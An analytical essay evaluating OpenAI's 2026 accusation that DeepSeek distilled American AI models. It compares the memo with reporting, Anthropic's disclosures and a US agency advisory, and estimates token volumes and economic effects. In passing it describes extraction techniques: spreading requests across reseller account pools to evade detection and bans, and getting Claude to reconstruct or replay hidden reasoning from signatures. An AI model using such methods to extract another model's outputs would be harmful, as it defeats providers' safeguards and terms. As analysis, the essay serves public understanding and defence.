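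Resellers cause a further problem because they hold large pools of accounts. One customer's requests may arrive through hundreds of accounts, and each account may carry requests from many customers. Even a large campaign can therefore involve few requests per account. According to Lawfare, Anthropic told lawmakers that a later campaign, which it attributed to operators affiliated with Alibaba, ran from 22 April to 5 June 2026 and used more than 25,000 fraudulent accounts for 28.8 million exchanges. That is an average of at most about 26 exchanges per account per day. A programmer could easily send that many in a morning, so the volume is suspicious only when someone connects the accounts.

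Resellers' accounts also carry other customers' requests for translations, emails and help with code. This mixture provides further cover, because the activity on any single account resembles that of a busy office.

The prompts still have to reach the model, so a lab can sometimes tell that somebody is distilling its model without knowing who. That kind of detection is all OpenAI needs to support its general claims about new methods, but to support its claims about DeepSeek, it must also have identified the people sending the prompts, which is harder, especially if the routers hid them well.

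### OpenAI's defenses

OpenAI told the committee that it had built several layers of protection. It said it hides its reasoning models' full chains of thought from customers, runs classifiers (models trained to recognize suspicious activity), has people review cases, and bans accounts that break its terms.

Hiding a model's reasoning protects some of the most useful training text, but a rival can still get practice problems, or judgments about which of two answers is better, from ordinary replies. If Chinese developers have moved toward multi-stage pipelines, this defense may be part of the reason. That would be consistent with The Deep View's account, in which OpenAI says its safeguards led to more sophisticated techniques.

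Classifiers have to find a small number of distillers among a very large number of legitimate users. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 accounts in a million are distilling, and that a classifier catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging 1% of everyone else. It would flag 90 distillers and almost 10,000 legitimate users, so fewer than one in a hundred flagged accounts would be distilling. This problem helps explain why OpenAI also needs human reviewers. Toner told the Senate that the leading American companies had had "mixed success" in stopping misuse of all kinds, and that many possible measures against distillation would also block normal commercial use.

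A ban does not stop the person behind an account from opening or buying another, and resellers plan for this. The House Select Committee on the CCP found that CloseAI's pricing page lists a "ban cost" next to expenses such as card fees and bandwidth. A business like that can pass the cost of OpenAI's bans on to its customers, so bans will stop the trade only if they push the price above what the access is worth.

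OpenAI acknowledged that distillation had continued and become more sophisticated despite its defenses. This is more believable because it was awkward for a technology company to tell Congress, although it also helped OpenAI's case for government assistance. OpenAI did not provide any measure of the trend, so its defenses might have stopped most of the activity or hardly any of it. Any increase in the cases it found could mean that there was more distillation or that its detectors had improved.

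### What OpenAI left out

The passages of the memo that reporters, the committee and policy analysts have quoted contain no figures. In them, OpenAI did not say how many accounts it linked to DeepSeek, how many requests those accounts sent, or when. It also did not name the models they queried or say how it connected the accounts to DeepSeek's employees.

These gaps probably come from the memo itself, since later readers had good reason to repeat any number they found. When the committee wrote up the evidence in April 2026, it gave counts of exchanges and accounts from Anthropic and a count of prompts from Google, but only phrases from OpenAI. CNAS did much the same in its discussion of scale. Toner, who cited the memo in her testimony, called Anthropic's report the most detailed of the three.

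The seriousness of the accusation depends on the missing details. A dozen accounts might belong to a few curious engineers, but a thousand would suggest an organized program. Anything DeepSeek collected after January 2025 came too late for the original R1, though it could have gone into a later model. Answers from OpenAI's best reasoning model would also be far more useful to DeepSeek than answers from a cheap older one.

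OpenAI may have held back to avoid showing evaders what it could detect. That is a good reason to withhold methods, but a less convincing reason to withhold totals. Anthropic has published totals and has also described, in outline, how it identified a culprit. *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* says that Anthropic traced one campaign to the Chinese firm MiniMax through request metadata and signs in the infrastructure, then checked the timing against MiniMax's public product plans. That is enough for readers to judge whether the procedure is sensible. OpenAI may have given the committee more in private, as it seems to have done in 2025.

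*OpenAI Claims China's DeepSeek Distilled US Models to Gain an Edge*, a Bloomberg story carried by Deccan Chronicle, reports that OpenAI declined to comment on the memo and that neither DeepSeek nor the Chinese embassy in Washington immediately responded. American security agencies named DeepSeek in a warning about distillation seven months later, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026), but the warning does not show what evidence OpenAI had in February.

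### How the headlines compare with the memo

The headline on one version of the Reuters story said that, according to OpenAI, DeepSeek had "trained its AI" by distilling American models. This goes further than the sentences Reuters quoted. In them, OpenAI wrote that DeepSeek employees had developed ways around its restrictions and had written code to collect outputs for distillation, but not that DeepSeek had finished training a model on those outputs.

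It is reasonable to suspect that DeepSeek used the data it collected, since companies don't usually build software to gather training data and then leave the data unused. But the quoted sentences don't rule out that DeepSeek collected too little to matter or rejected what it collected. OpenAI's 2025 statement to the committee matches the headline better, because in it OpenAI said that R1 itself showed traces of OpenAI's models.

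Seetharaman and Arámburo (2026) were more careful in the story itself, *OpenAI says China's DeepSeek trained its AI by distilling US models*, which opens by saying that DeepSeek "is targeting" American companies to replicate their models. That describes an attempt in progress. Bloomberg's opening says more specifically that DeepSeek was using the results to train R1's successor. This is the only part of the coverage that ties the recent activity to a particular model, and it is Bloomberg's paraphrase. DeepSeek had not released the successor, so outsiders could not check it for traces of OpenAI's models.

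Policy writers and the committee have also restated the memo in stronger terms:

| Source | How it describes the allegation | What OpenAI's quoted sentences support |
|---|---|---|
| House Select Committee on the CCP | DeepSeek itself used routers to mask its source | Accounts "associated with" its employees were "developing methods" that involved routers |
| FDD | DeepSeek "had stolen" OpenAI's intellectual property | Employees evaded access restrictions and wrote code to collect outputs |
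| Just Security | The February 2026 disclosures documented distillation "at an industrial scale" | No volumes; the counts came from Anthropic and Google |
| CNAS | OpenAI and other labs attributed campaigns to Chinese entities "with high confidence" | "Observed" for the accounts and "know" for the code, with no basis given for either |

The committee's version is closest to the original, since people who develop a way around a block generally use it. FDD's is furthest from it because "stolen" is a legal conclusion, while the conduct OpenAI described is most clearly a breach of its terms.

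## The evidence for the accusation and how much it explains

People who say that DeepSeek distilled American models may be making any of three claims, and each needs different evidence:

1. DeepSeek's staff collected outputs from American models against the owners' rules. An owner can show this from its access logs, if it can tie the accounts to DeepSeek.
2. DeepSeek trained its own models on those outputs. The best evidence would be DeepSeek's training data, its internal records, or testimony from someone who worked on the models.
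3. This training accounts for much of what DeepSeek's models can do. To show that, somebody would have to compare a DeepSeek model with an otherwise identical one trained without the outputs.

There is now good public evidence of collection and some evidence of training, but very little about the size of the effect.

### Collecting outputs from Claude

On 23 February 2026, eleven days after the memo, Anthropic published the kind of detail OpenAI had left out. It accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, an exchange being a prompt and its reply. DeepSeek is the best known of the three companies, but its part was by far the smallest:

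| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Approximate share |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | over 13 million | 79% |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | 21% |
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | 1% |

According to Anthropic, DeepSeek's prompts had three main purposes. Some asked Claude to reason through a wide range of tasks. Others had Claude grade answers against a rubric so that its grades could serve as the reward in reinforcement learning. The rest asked for acceptable versions of politically sensitive questions. In one technique, DeepSeek gave Claude a finished answer and asked it to imagine and write out the reasoning behind it, step by step. This gives a developer worked solutions even if the model's owner hides the real chain of thought. The reconstructed reasoning may differ from the steps Claude actually took, but it can still be useful for training.

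The accounts shared payment methods, sent identical patterns of traffic and coordinated their timing, which connects them to one another but not to DeepSeek. Anthropic said it traced them to specific researchers at DeepSeek through request metadata, the technical information that accompanies a prompt. It did not publish the metadata or the names, so outsiders have to trust its account, and Anthropic, like OpenAI, competes with DeepSeek. Still, tracing accounts to individuals is a much more specific claim than OpenAI's "associated with DeepSeek employees".

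Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, thought the February figures showed a minor effort. He guessed in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that a small team had done the distillation and that much of DeepSeek's training organization hadn't known about it. That was a reasonable reading of 150,000 exchanges, but Anthropic's report seven months later makes it harder to defend.

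Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) attributed over 12.1 million exchanges to DeepSeek in 14 days of July, about 80 times the February figure. Many of the requests came from DeepSeek's own customers. DeepSeek allegedly checked incoming requests for text showing that the customer was using an outside coding tool, such as Claude Code or OpenCode. It then forwarded some of those customers' requests to Claude, returned Claude's answers as its own, and kept exchanges for training. One person whose requests it forwarded was working with data from a Russian defense agency, and the requests contained live passwords for a government database.

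A few engineers could open Claude accounts without telling anyone, but they could hardly reroute the company's customer traffic for two weeks without their managers noticing. If Anthropic is right about July, DeepSeek as a company was responsible.

Anyone can host DeepSeek's open-weight models, so a dishonest third party could sell access to "DeepSeek" and secretly pass the requests to Claude. Anthropic expressed high confidence in its attributions but did not explain how it ruled this out. It also found that some accounts in a pool used by Alibaba were carrying requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. Shared proxies like these make it harder to attribute traffic to one company.

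The July exchanges make OpenAI's account of DeepSeek's behavior more believable, but they came five months after the memo, so they cannot confirm what OpenAI had seen before February.

### Evidence about OpenAI's and Google's models

DeepSeek's use of Claude is only indirect evidence that it used OpenAI's models, but the connection is fairly strong, because both companies block access from China and the same resellers often sell both. Still, a developer might use Claude as a grader and never send a prompt to ChatGPT. Anthropic said that in some cases industry partners had seen the same actors on their own platforms, but it didn't say whether DeepSeek was one of those cases or OpenAI one of the partners.

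Microsoft's 2024 observation concerns OpenAI's models directly and is early enough to bear on the original R1. Data that leaves through an API is normally just replies to prompts, although Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* describes people "exfiltrating" it, which suggests a break-in. Microsoft has its own security researchers, so its account does more than repeat OpenAI's claim, but as OpenAI's partner it is not neutral. Without a count of the requests or a firm identification of who made them, the observation supports little more than a suspicion that DeepSeek was collecting OpenAI's outputs before R1.

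In its report of 12 February, Google described a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts meant to extract Gemini's reasoning, but it named no company, so the report adds no evidence about DeepSeek. CNAS acknowledges that Google did not identify particular actors, but later contradicts this by including Google among the companies whose reports attributed campaigns to particular Chinese entities with high confidence.

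Later accusations against Moonshot need the same care, and neither they nor the doubts about them are evidence of what DeepSeek did. On 30 September 2026, OpenAI alleged that Moonshot had used distillation on a wide scale (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*). US officials had made similar claims about Moonshot's Kimi K3 model in July. Researchers replied that evidence was lacking, and some pointed to the model's technical innovations (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*).

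### Training on the outputs

The US government has made the most direct claim that DeepSeek trained on what it collected. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*, a September 2026 advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI, stated as fact that DeepSeek had run an organized campaign since at least late 2024. It said DeepSeek used the campaign to generate synthetic data for its models, including V3, a general model, and R1, which DeepSeek built on V3.

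These agencies can collect intelligence that no AI company has, so their statement deserves some weight. But they did not say how they knew. The only footnote in their passage on DeepSeek cites the company's own V3 report for its training costs.

The advisory also has a problem with dates. NSA, CISA and FBI listed twelve American models that DeepSeek had distilled "between late 2024 and mid-2025" to train R1 and V3. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, and most of the models on the list are newer:

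| Models on the agencies' list | Release | Could they have helped train the original R1? |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, GPT-4o | 2023 and 2024 | Yes |
| Claude 3.7 | February 2025 | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash previews | Spring 2025 | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | No |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | No |
| GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 | August 2025 | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | No |

The other two entries, "GPT-4 Mini" and "GPT-4 Nano", are not exact product names, so their dates are uncertain. The agencies may have meant R1 and V3 to include DeepSeek's 2025 updates, which would remove most of the difficulty. Even so, Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out well after mid-2025, so either the period or the list must be wrong.

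The list also omits o1, the OpenAI reasoning model that R1 most resembled. OpenAI had told the Select Committee in 2025 that DeepSeek employees extracted "reasoning outputs", and many people took this to mean that R1 had learned to reason from o1. GPT-4 and GPT-4o are not reasoning models and have no hidden chain of thought to extract. The agencies said DeepSeek targeted reasoning capabilities, and they may have left models off the list, but the advisory doesn't confirm the most damaging claim about R1, that it learned to reason from o1.

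The evidence that DeepSeek intended to use the outputs for training is better for 2026. Anthropic alleged that DeepSeek recovered reasoning that Claude normally withholds. When Claude answers through the API, it returns a "thinking signature", a reference that lets the system look up the full reasoning if the conversation continues. DeepSeek allegedly saved the signature, opened a new session, and got Claude to turn the signature back into the original text. That text is very useful for training a reasoning model but of little use to a customer who wants working code.

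Anthropic said that Alibaba had used its campaign to distill Claude's abilities into three named versions of its Qwen models. It also said that DeepSeek was collecting exchanges with Claude for training, but it did not name a DeepSeek model trained on them.

### What DeepSeek and the Chinese government have said

DeepSeek did not immediately respond to the memo. It had published a paper on R1 in *Nature* five months earlier, and its researchers had told the journal's referees that R1 did not learn by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. They acknowledged that some of the web pages used to train the base model contained answers written by OpenAI's models, but said they had not deliberately added such text.

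DeepSeek says R1 learned to reason mainly through reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. DeepSeek then had an intermediate version of the model write solutions and used the good ones for supervised fine-tuning. According to *DeepSeek R1*, a summary of the model's documentation, this stage used about 600,000 reasoning examples and 200,000 non-reasoning examples. Some of the non-reasoning examples came from the set DeepSeek had used to fine-tune V3.

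DeepSeek's denial covers less than OpenAI's 2025 accusation. DeepSeek could truthfully say it had not copied OpenAI's reasoning examples even if it had used OpenAI's models to grade answers or filter data, which OpenAI also alleged. It could also have used them for V3's fine-tuning set, part of which it reused in R1. The amount of reused text would be small, however. The general examples, which include the reused ones, make up 22% of R1's fine-tuning examples but only about 6% of the tokens, based on the figures in *DeepSeek R1*. The denial also doesn't cover Claude, or anything DeepSeek did in 2026.

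The Chinese government's fullest reply was to the September advisory. In *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, a report in the state-run *Global Times*, Chen and Li (2026) write that a Commerce Ministry spokesperson called the American allegations groundless. The spokesperson described distillation as a neutral technique used by developers everywhere, including in the United States, and accused Washington of a double standard. The spokesperson also said China would take "resolute countermeasures" if the United States used distillation as a pretext for suppressing Chinese companies. According to *Anthropic称中国大模型泄露中国用户数据给其模型用于“蒸馏”训练* (2026), an article in the Chinese business publication Caixin, the ministry said the charges had no basis in fact or law.

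The American companies accuse the Chinese companies of using fake accounts and disguising their locations. The ministry is right that distillation is common, but that doesn't answer this charge. It also calls the allegations groundless without explaining what the Chinese companies were doing with the accounts.

### How much text DeepSeek collected

Nobody outside DeepSeek can inspect its training data, so analysts have tried to estimate whether it collected enough text, usually measured in tokens, to matter. In Interconnects, Lambert assumed that each exchange with Claude contained 10,000 to 25,000 tokens and estimated a total of 150 to 400 billion. He called this a substantial amount that could meaningfully improve a model's later training.

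Lambert's total covered only Moonshot and MiniMax; he left out DeepSeek as too small to matter. CNAS attributes the same range to him as an estimate for all three companies. Including DeepSeek would barely change the total, but presenting it this way makes the number look like evidence about DeepSeek.

At Lambert's rate, the 150,000 exchanges in Anthropic's February report give

$$150{,}000 \times 10{,}000 = 1.5\text{ billion} \quad\text{to}\quad 150{,}000 \times 25{,}000 = 3.75\text{ billion tokens.}$$

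CNAS compares the stolen text with R1's supervised fine-tuning data, which the research group Epoch AI estimated at 6.4 billion tokens. That estimate is about the right size, since *DeepSeek R1* gives the number of examples in each subject and their average length, which multiply out to about 4.3 billion tokens in total.

| Body of text | Tokens |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek's exchanges with Claude, February 2026 report | 1.5 to 3.75 billion |
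| R1's fine-tuning data, from example counts | 4.3 billion |
| R1's fine-tuning data, Epoch AI's estimate | 6.4 billion |
| Fine-tuning data for Olmo 3, an open American model | 20 billion |
| DeepSeek's exchanges with Claude, 14 days of July 2026 | 121 to 303 billion |
| Moonshot's and MiniMax's exchanges, February 2026 report | 150 to 400 billion |
| V3's pre-training data | 14.8 trillion |

CNAS argued that even when divided among the three companies, the extracted text would exceed R1's fine-tuning data "by orders of magnitude". An equal division gives each company 50 to 133 billion tokens, or 8 to 21 times Epoch's figure, which is roughly one order of magnitude. More importantly, the actual division was far from equal, and DeepSeek's share was only 23% to 59% of Epoch's figure. The comparison holds for MiniMax and, by a smaller margin, for Moonshot, but it fails for DeepSeek, whose model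 CNAS used as the basis for comparison.

DeepSeek's total is probably lower still, because Lambert's assumed rate looks high for this kind of work. The examples in R1's own fine-tuning set average about 5,400 tokens, and at that length DeepSeek's exchanges would total roughly 0.8 billion tokens. When Claude graded an answer, much of the text in the exchange would have been DeepSeek's own, and the grade may have been short.

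Lambert, however, slightly understated how much 150,000 samples could help DeepSeek when he wrote in Interconnects that they were "only scratching the surface" and would have a negligible effect on its next model. R1's whole fine-tuning set had about 800,000 examples, so 150,000 good ones would have been a sizable addition. His conclusion is still likely to be right for the February campaign, since the exchanges were spread over several purposes and some were clearly experiments.

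The July figures give a different answer. At Lambert's rate, 12.1 million exchanges contain 121 to 303 billion tokens, or 19 to 47 times Epoch's figure for R1. Even at R1's average length, they contain about 65 billion, ten times Epoch's figure. CNAS's comparison, published in June, would have been much closer to the truth for DeepSeek had it come out a month later.

The July numbers include some double counting. A coding tool usually sends the model the whole conversation again at every step, so a long session can produce dozens of exchanges that mostly repeat one another. DeepSeek may also have forwarded some requests mainly to give customers a better answer. The amount of new, usable training text was therefore smaller than the token counts suggest, perhaps by a lot.

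### Experiments on the gains from distillation

The volume of training data is a crude guide to its benefit. While trying to reproduce R1, Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models, fine-tuned models on R1's solutions to mathematics problems. Its *Open R1* reports that a set covering 94,000 problems gave better results than an extended set covering 131,000, probably because the extra problems were easier. Lambert wrote in Interconnects that researchers often find that a particular teacher model's outputs unexpectedly harm a student model, and that working out how to use them is a research problem in itself.

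Well-chosen data can produce large gains. Anthropic trained student models on the outputs of its Claude Opus 4.8 and tested them on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs for models to fix. Xu (许, 2026), in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, reports that a student trained on Claude's full reasoning scored 80.4%, while one trained on summaries of the reasoning scored 71.8%, failing on 44% more problems.

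This experiment helps explain why DeepSeek would make the effort to recover Claude's hidden reasoning. It does not show how much distillation helps overall, because both student models were distilled. Measuring that would also require the same student's score before it was trained on any of Claude's text. The student trained on summaries still did well, so hiding the full reasoning reduces the benefit of distillation but does not eliminate it.

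Anthropic also said in its September report that distillation can bring significant gains from fewer exchanges than Chinese companies harvested, but it gave no figures in that passage. Epoch AI has measured some publicly available distilled models and, according to CNAS, found meaningful improvement on specific benchmarks. Both findings are plausible, but improvement on one benchmark falls far short of explaining a whole model.

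Reinforcement learning limits what a teacher can contribute. As Lambert explained in Interconnects, the student has to generate its own attempts at each problem, which takes most of the computing power. Another model's solutions cannot replace those attempts. A teacher can still grade them, and Anthropic said DeepSeek had used Claude for rubric-based grading. But Lambert doubted that DeepSeek had connected Claude to a live training run, because its access was spread across so many accounts. DeepSeek could more easily have been testing rubrics or collecting grades to use later.

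The situation may have changed again since the summer. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), published in October, describes early evidence that new defenses had cut the data harvested by distillers by about 90 to 99 percent. If that holds, the progress of Chinese models over the next year will be an imperfect test of how much they relied on Claude, because their developers may switch to another American model or may already have enough text stored.

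### DeepSeek's models since the memo

The successor to R1 that Bloomberg mentioned was presumably V4, which DeepSeek has since released as an open-weight model in two sizes. According to Kili Technology, which sells training data services, V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters and uses 49 billion for each token, while V4-Flash has 284 billion and uses 13 billion. DeepSeek trained the models on more than 32 trillion tokens, over twice as many as for V3.

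V4 took considerably more computing power than its predecessor. Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1* uses a standard rule, in which pre-training takes about six operations per active parameter per token. For V3, with 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens, that gives

$$6 \times (37\times10^{9}) \times (14.8\times10^{12}) \approx 3.3\times10^{24}.$$

The same rule gives about $9.4\times10^{24}$ operations for V4-Pro if it trained on 32 trillion tokens, nearly three times as many as for V3. A model trained with that much more computing power and data should be better than V3 even if DeepSeek had never prompted Claude.

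In February an American official said the United States believed DeepSeek had trained its latest model on smuggled Nvidia Blackwell chips, according to Just Security. The distillation charge could also be true, but Claude's and ChatGPT's outputs would then explain less of the model's performance than if DeepSeek had lacked those chips.

DeepSeek says it used distillation to train V4, with its own models as the teachers. According to Kili Technology, DeepSeek trained specialists in different subjects separately, then merged ten teachers into one model. In this method, called on-policy distillation, the student model writes its own answers and the teachers correct them.

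That account does not cover what the specialists were trained on. If DeepSeek used Claude's outputs to improve a coding specialist and then distilled the specialist into V4, Claude would have contributed indirectly, and V4 might show few signs of it. CNAS also points out that once one Chinese developer has absorbed a capability from an American model, others can distill it from that developer's open model. V4 could therefore have gained from Claude through text from another Chinese company's model.

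### How much of DeepSeek's ability distillation explains

NSA, CISA and FBI made the strongest claim, calling distillation "the critical core" of the Chinese companies' development. They inferred this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. The inference is weak, because a company's effort to get something shows that the company wants it, not how much it helps. The agencies wrote that six companies together extracted "billions of tokens", while DeepSeek alone pre-trained V3 on 14.8 trillion. Such a small ratio is an odd basis for calling distillation the core of the companies' development, though it does not rule the claim out, because fine-tuning text is far more valuable per token than web pages.

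CNAS makes a more careful case, arguing that these are capable companies in a harsh market, so their investment in distillation would be "a remarkable strategic error" if it were not helping them. It adds that Chinese researchers have described their industry as dependent on the practice. Wang Xiang of Fudan University, for example, said that Chinese companies "must break free from their reliance on shortcuts". China also has a less developed industry for selling expert-written training data and practice environments, which suggests that its AI companies get such material elsewhere.

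The argument from investment shows only that the benefit exceeds the cost, and the cost can be low. At an illustrative price of $15 per million tokens, the upper estimate for DeepSeek's February exchanges would cost about $56,000. A company training large models would readily spend that on an experiment that might fail. The argument is stronger for the July campaign, which was a much bigger commitment and put customers' trust in DeepSeek at risk as well as its money. The remarks by Chinese researchers are useful evidence about the industry, but they are not specifically about DeepSeek.

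Toner agrees that the evidence of distillation is strong and that distillation gives Chinese models a boost. But she told the Senate that it was unlikely to be "the sole—or even primary—factor" in how quickly Chinese companies follow American ones. She considered several other causes, some legitimate and some not, at least as important. She warned against making policy on the assumption that Chinese progress comes only from theft, because Chinese scientists and engineers are "genuinely innovative".

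CNAS and Toner disagree less than they seem to. CNAS argues that distillation matters enough for the government to act, which could be true even if it explained only a small part of China's progress. Toner compares distillation with other causes of that progress. They would disagree more sharply about what would happen if distillation stopped, which depends on how easily Chinese developers could replace what they get from it.

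Distillation gives Chinese companies access to computing power, of which they have far less than their American rivals. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. When a Chinese developer has Claude write its training examples, the computation runs on American chips. Lambert writes in Interconnects that distillation is a shortcut to more computing power, and that getting around a ban on a model is much easier than smuggling tens of thousands of chips.

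The direct saving in compute looks small for DeepSeek, though. Generating a token takes about two operations per active parameter, so V4-Pro could write 300 billion tokens with about $3\times10^{22}$ operations, around 0.3% of the estimate for its pre-training. Generation uses chips less efficiently than training, so its share of chip time would be higher, perhaps by several times, but still manageable. If DeepSeek gained much from Claude, it was probably because Claude's answers were better than its own. DeepSeek could partly make up for that by generating many attempts and keeping the best, which would multiply the compute needed, but it cannot select a good answer to a problem that its model never solves.

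This suggests that distillation is most valuable where the American model is clearly ahead. In early 2026 that was agentic work, in which a model carries out long tasks with software tools, and Anthropic found that Moonshot and MiniMax were concentrating on it. DeepSeek had much less need to train on another model's outputs for mathematics, where many models were already good and a computer can check the answers. R1 became known largely for mathematics and code, so it is poor evidence that distillation explains everything.

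No outsider can currently quantify how much distillation helped. CNAS says a proper measurement would require training the same Chinese model twice, once with the distilled data and once without. Researchers would need the developer's base model, its private training data, and the distilled text, which is scattered across the records of several American companies. DeepSeek has published the base model it used for R1, so for R1 the obstacle is the data. CNAS estimates that the training runs for a leading model today would cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and the result might not apply to the next generation of models.

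Comparing finished models doesn't show how much distillation contributed to their performance. CNAS notes that Chinese models come closer to American ones on science and coding tests than on abstract puzzles such as ARC-AGI. One would expect this pattern if Chinese companies had distilled the skills that are easiest to extract, but also if they had put their limited resources into skills that customers pay for.

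Smaller experiments could narrow the range. A researcher could fine-tune an open base model on different amounts of text from a teacher model, with its developer's permission, and see where the gains level off. Nobody would know how closely this matched DeepSeek's procedure, but it would show whether a few billion tokens can plausibly make a large difference. DeepSeek could do the real comparison itself, since developers routinely test what each dataset adds to a model, but to publish the result it would have to admit to having the data.

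## The charge of free-riding and the risk to US investment

OpenAI accused DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride", an economics term for benefiting from something without paying a fair share of the cost of providing it. The usual examples are public goods such as street lighting, which a town can't switch off for one resident who refuses to pay. If enough residents refuse, the town may never install the lights, even though everyone wants them.

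OpenAI's models work just as well after a rival has copied their answers. A rival that trains its own model on those answers may have paid for all of them, since OpenAI can refuse to serve people who don't pay, but it still avoids most of the cost of the research that made the answers good.

Suppose a model costs $300 million to develop, and the developer earns $3 on every million tokens it sells, after the cost of running the model. It must sell 100 trillion tokens to recover the development cost. A distiller buys 300 billion tokens, roughly the upper estimate for DeepSeek's exchanges with Claude in July 2026. That purchase contributes $900,000, or 0.3% of the development cost. If the distiller's new model then takes 1% of the developer's sales, the developer loses $3 million. If the developer also has to cut its margin to $2 per million tokens to keep its other customers, it loses another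 $99 million.

The numbers are made up, but they show why a lab would forbid these sales instead of charging for them. In the example, most of the damage comes from the lower price and very little from lost customers. CNAS writes more generally that enabling a competitor costs a lab more than it earns from the competitor's queries.

Some distillers don't pay for the answers. ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026), a summary of a Hacker News report, mentions stolen credit cards and illegally obtained API keys. It does not identify which of the seven labs benefited.

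Free-riding in the broad sense is normal in AI. The T in ChatGPT stands for transformer, a design that Google researchers published in 2017. *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (Sokhansanj, 2026) points out that AI developers have all benefited from open-source software and published research. Elon Musk testified in his lawsuit against Sam Altman that his company xAI had done at least some distillation of OpenAI's models, and that "generally AI companies distill other AI companies". DeepSeek also gives something back, because anyone, including OpenAI, can download its models and read its papers for free.

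The term "free-riding" therefore fits what OpenAI alleges, but it doesn't establish that DeepSeek did anything wrong. That depends on whether DeepSeek broke any rules and whether it caused harm.

### The investment argument and where it came from

Commentators have built a larger argument on the memo, in which distillation threatens the investment behind American AI. Bloomberg's reporters supplied much of it on the first day. A few days later, Semafor's *US firms accused Chinese rivals of training their AIs using American models* (2026) added that DeepSeek could get the benefit of OpenAI's expensive training "without the investment". Just Security has since made the fullest case. The argument has five steps:

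| Step | Who made it |
|---|---|
| 1. Frontier models cost billions of dollars to develop | Bloomberg's reporters, in the Taipei Times |
| 2. A rival can copy much of their value cheaply | OpenAI, in part, when it wrote of free-riding on its "capabilities"; Semafor added the saving |
| 3. Free or cheap Chinese models then take customers | Bloomberg's reporters |
| 4. American companies lose the income that pays for further work | Just Security |
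| 5. The US lead over China shrinks | Bloomberg's reporters and Semafor |

Some summaries on social media said OpenAI had warned that distillation steals from years of American investment. None of the passages that reporters have quoted from the memo contains that phrase. It probably began as a loose paraphrase of Bloomberg's paragraph about companies that "have invested billions of dollars in AI infrastructure", which the reporters wrote in their own voice. OpenAI very likely agrees with the sentiment.

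"Billions" is right for a leading company's total spending, but too high for one training run of a frontier model. CNAS puts a run in the hundreds of millions of dollars today and cites an Epoch AI projection that the cost will pass $1 billion by 2027. The rest of a company's spending goes to data centers, staff, and failed experiments.

The roughly $6 million that DeepSeek reported for training covers only the final, successful run, so the common comparison with these sums is misleading. In Stanford FSI's *Taking Stock of the DeepSeek Shock*, Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies says the total could be "much higher". Unnamed experts told Reuters that the chips for the earlier stages could have cost more than $1 billion. If they are right, DeepSeek has invested heavily in its own research, even if it also took from others.

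The White House has been fairly cautious about how much of a model's performance distillation can copy. In an April 2026 memo quoted by Defense One (2026), it said that models built through unauthorized distillation "do not replicate the full performance of the original", but that they let foreign companies sell much cheaper products that seem about as good on certain tests. A customer who chooses a model by its benchmark scores might still switch, and be disappointed later. OpenAI was careful too. Defense One quotes it as having seen evidence "indicative of ongoing attempts by DeepSeek to distill" American models, which leaves open how well the attempts worked.

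### Prices and customers

DeepSeek charges no subscription for its chatbot, but distillation is only one possible reason. Chinese technology companies are fighting a price war at home, and those that pay people to use their products aren't basing their prices on development costs. In *China's AI Giveaway War*, Osawa describes companies handing out gifts and cash over the 2026 Lunar New Year to attract users. ByteDance ran a sweepstakes for users of its chatbot.

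Open weights also push prices down. Once DeepSeek has released a model, any company with suitable chips can sell access to it without having to recover the cost of training it. Competition should then bring the price close to the cost of running the model. This would happen even if DeepSeek had never sent a prompt to ChatGPT, and it also happens with American open-weight models. Distillation adds to the pressure only to the extent that it improves the Chinese models.

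OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has rejected the idea that Chinese models will undercut his company. "It's not the case that open source models are magically cheap," he told reporters in July 2026, according to Semafor. "Everything is running on the same hardware." He said OpenAI aimed to be the cheapest choice for any task and was building its own chips and data centers to gain a lasting advantage.

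Brockman is right that running a model costs money whoever trained it, but some models need less computation than others. DeepSeek's smaller V4-Flash needs only about a quarter as much per token as V4-Pro. He was also talking about the cost of running models, while the free-riding charge is about the cost of developing them. OpenAI could match a Chinese model's running costs and still be at a disadvantage, because its prices also have to cover its research.

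Brockman's remarks are nonetheless hard to reconcile with the investment argument. If OpenAI expects to be the cheapest supplier, it can't also expect Chinese models to take its customers by charging less. He added that people had not cared about price "three months ago", which would be around April. By his account, then, few of OpenAI's customers were choosing models based on price when it sent the memo in February. But he had reason to sound confident because he was promoting his company to journalists, and OpenAI had reason to sound worried when it wrote to Congress.

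Some American companies have switched to Chinese open models. FDD names Airbnb among the large firms that use them for customer support and for developing internal code. American cloud companies also profit from these models. According to CNAS, Amazon, Google and Microsoft offer models from DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot on their platforms. When an American business rents DeepSeek's model from Microsoft, OpenAI may lose a sale, but Microsoft, which is OpenAI's partner, receives the money.

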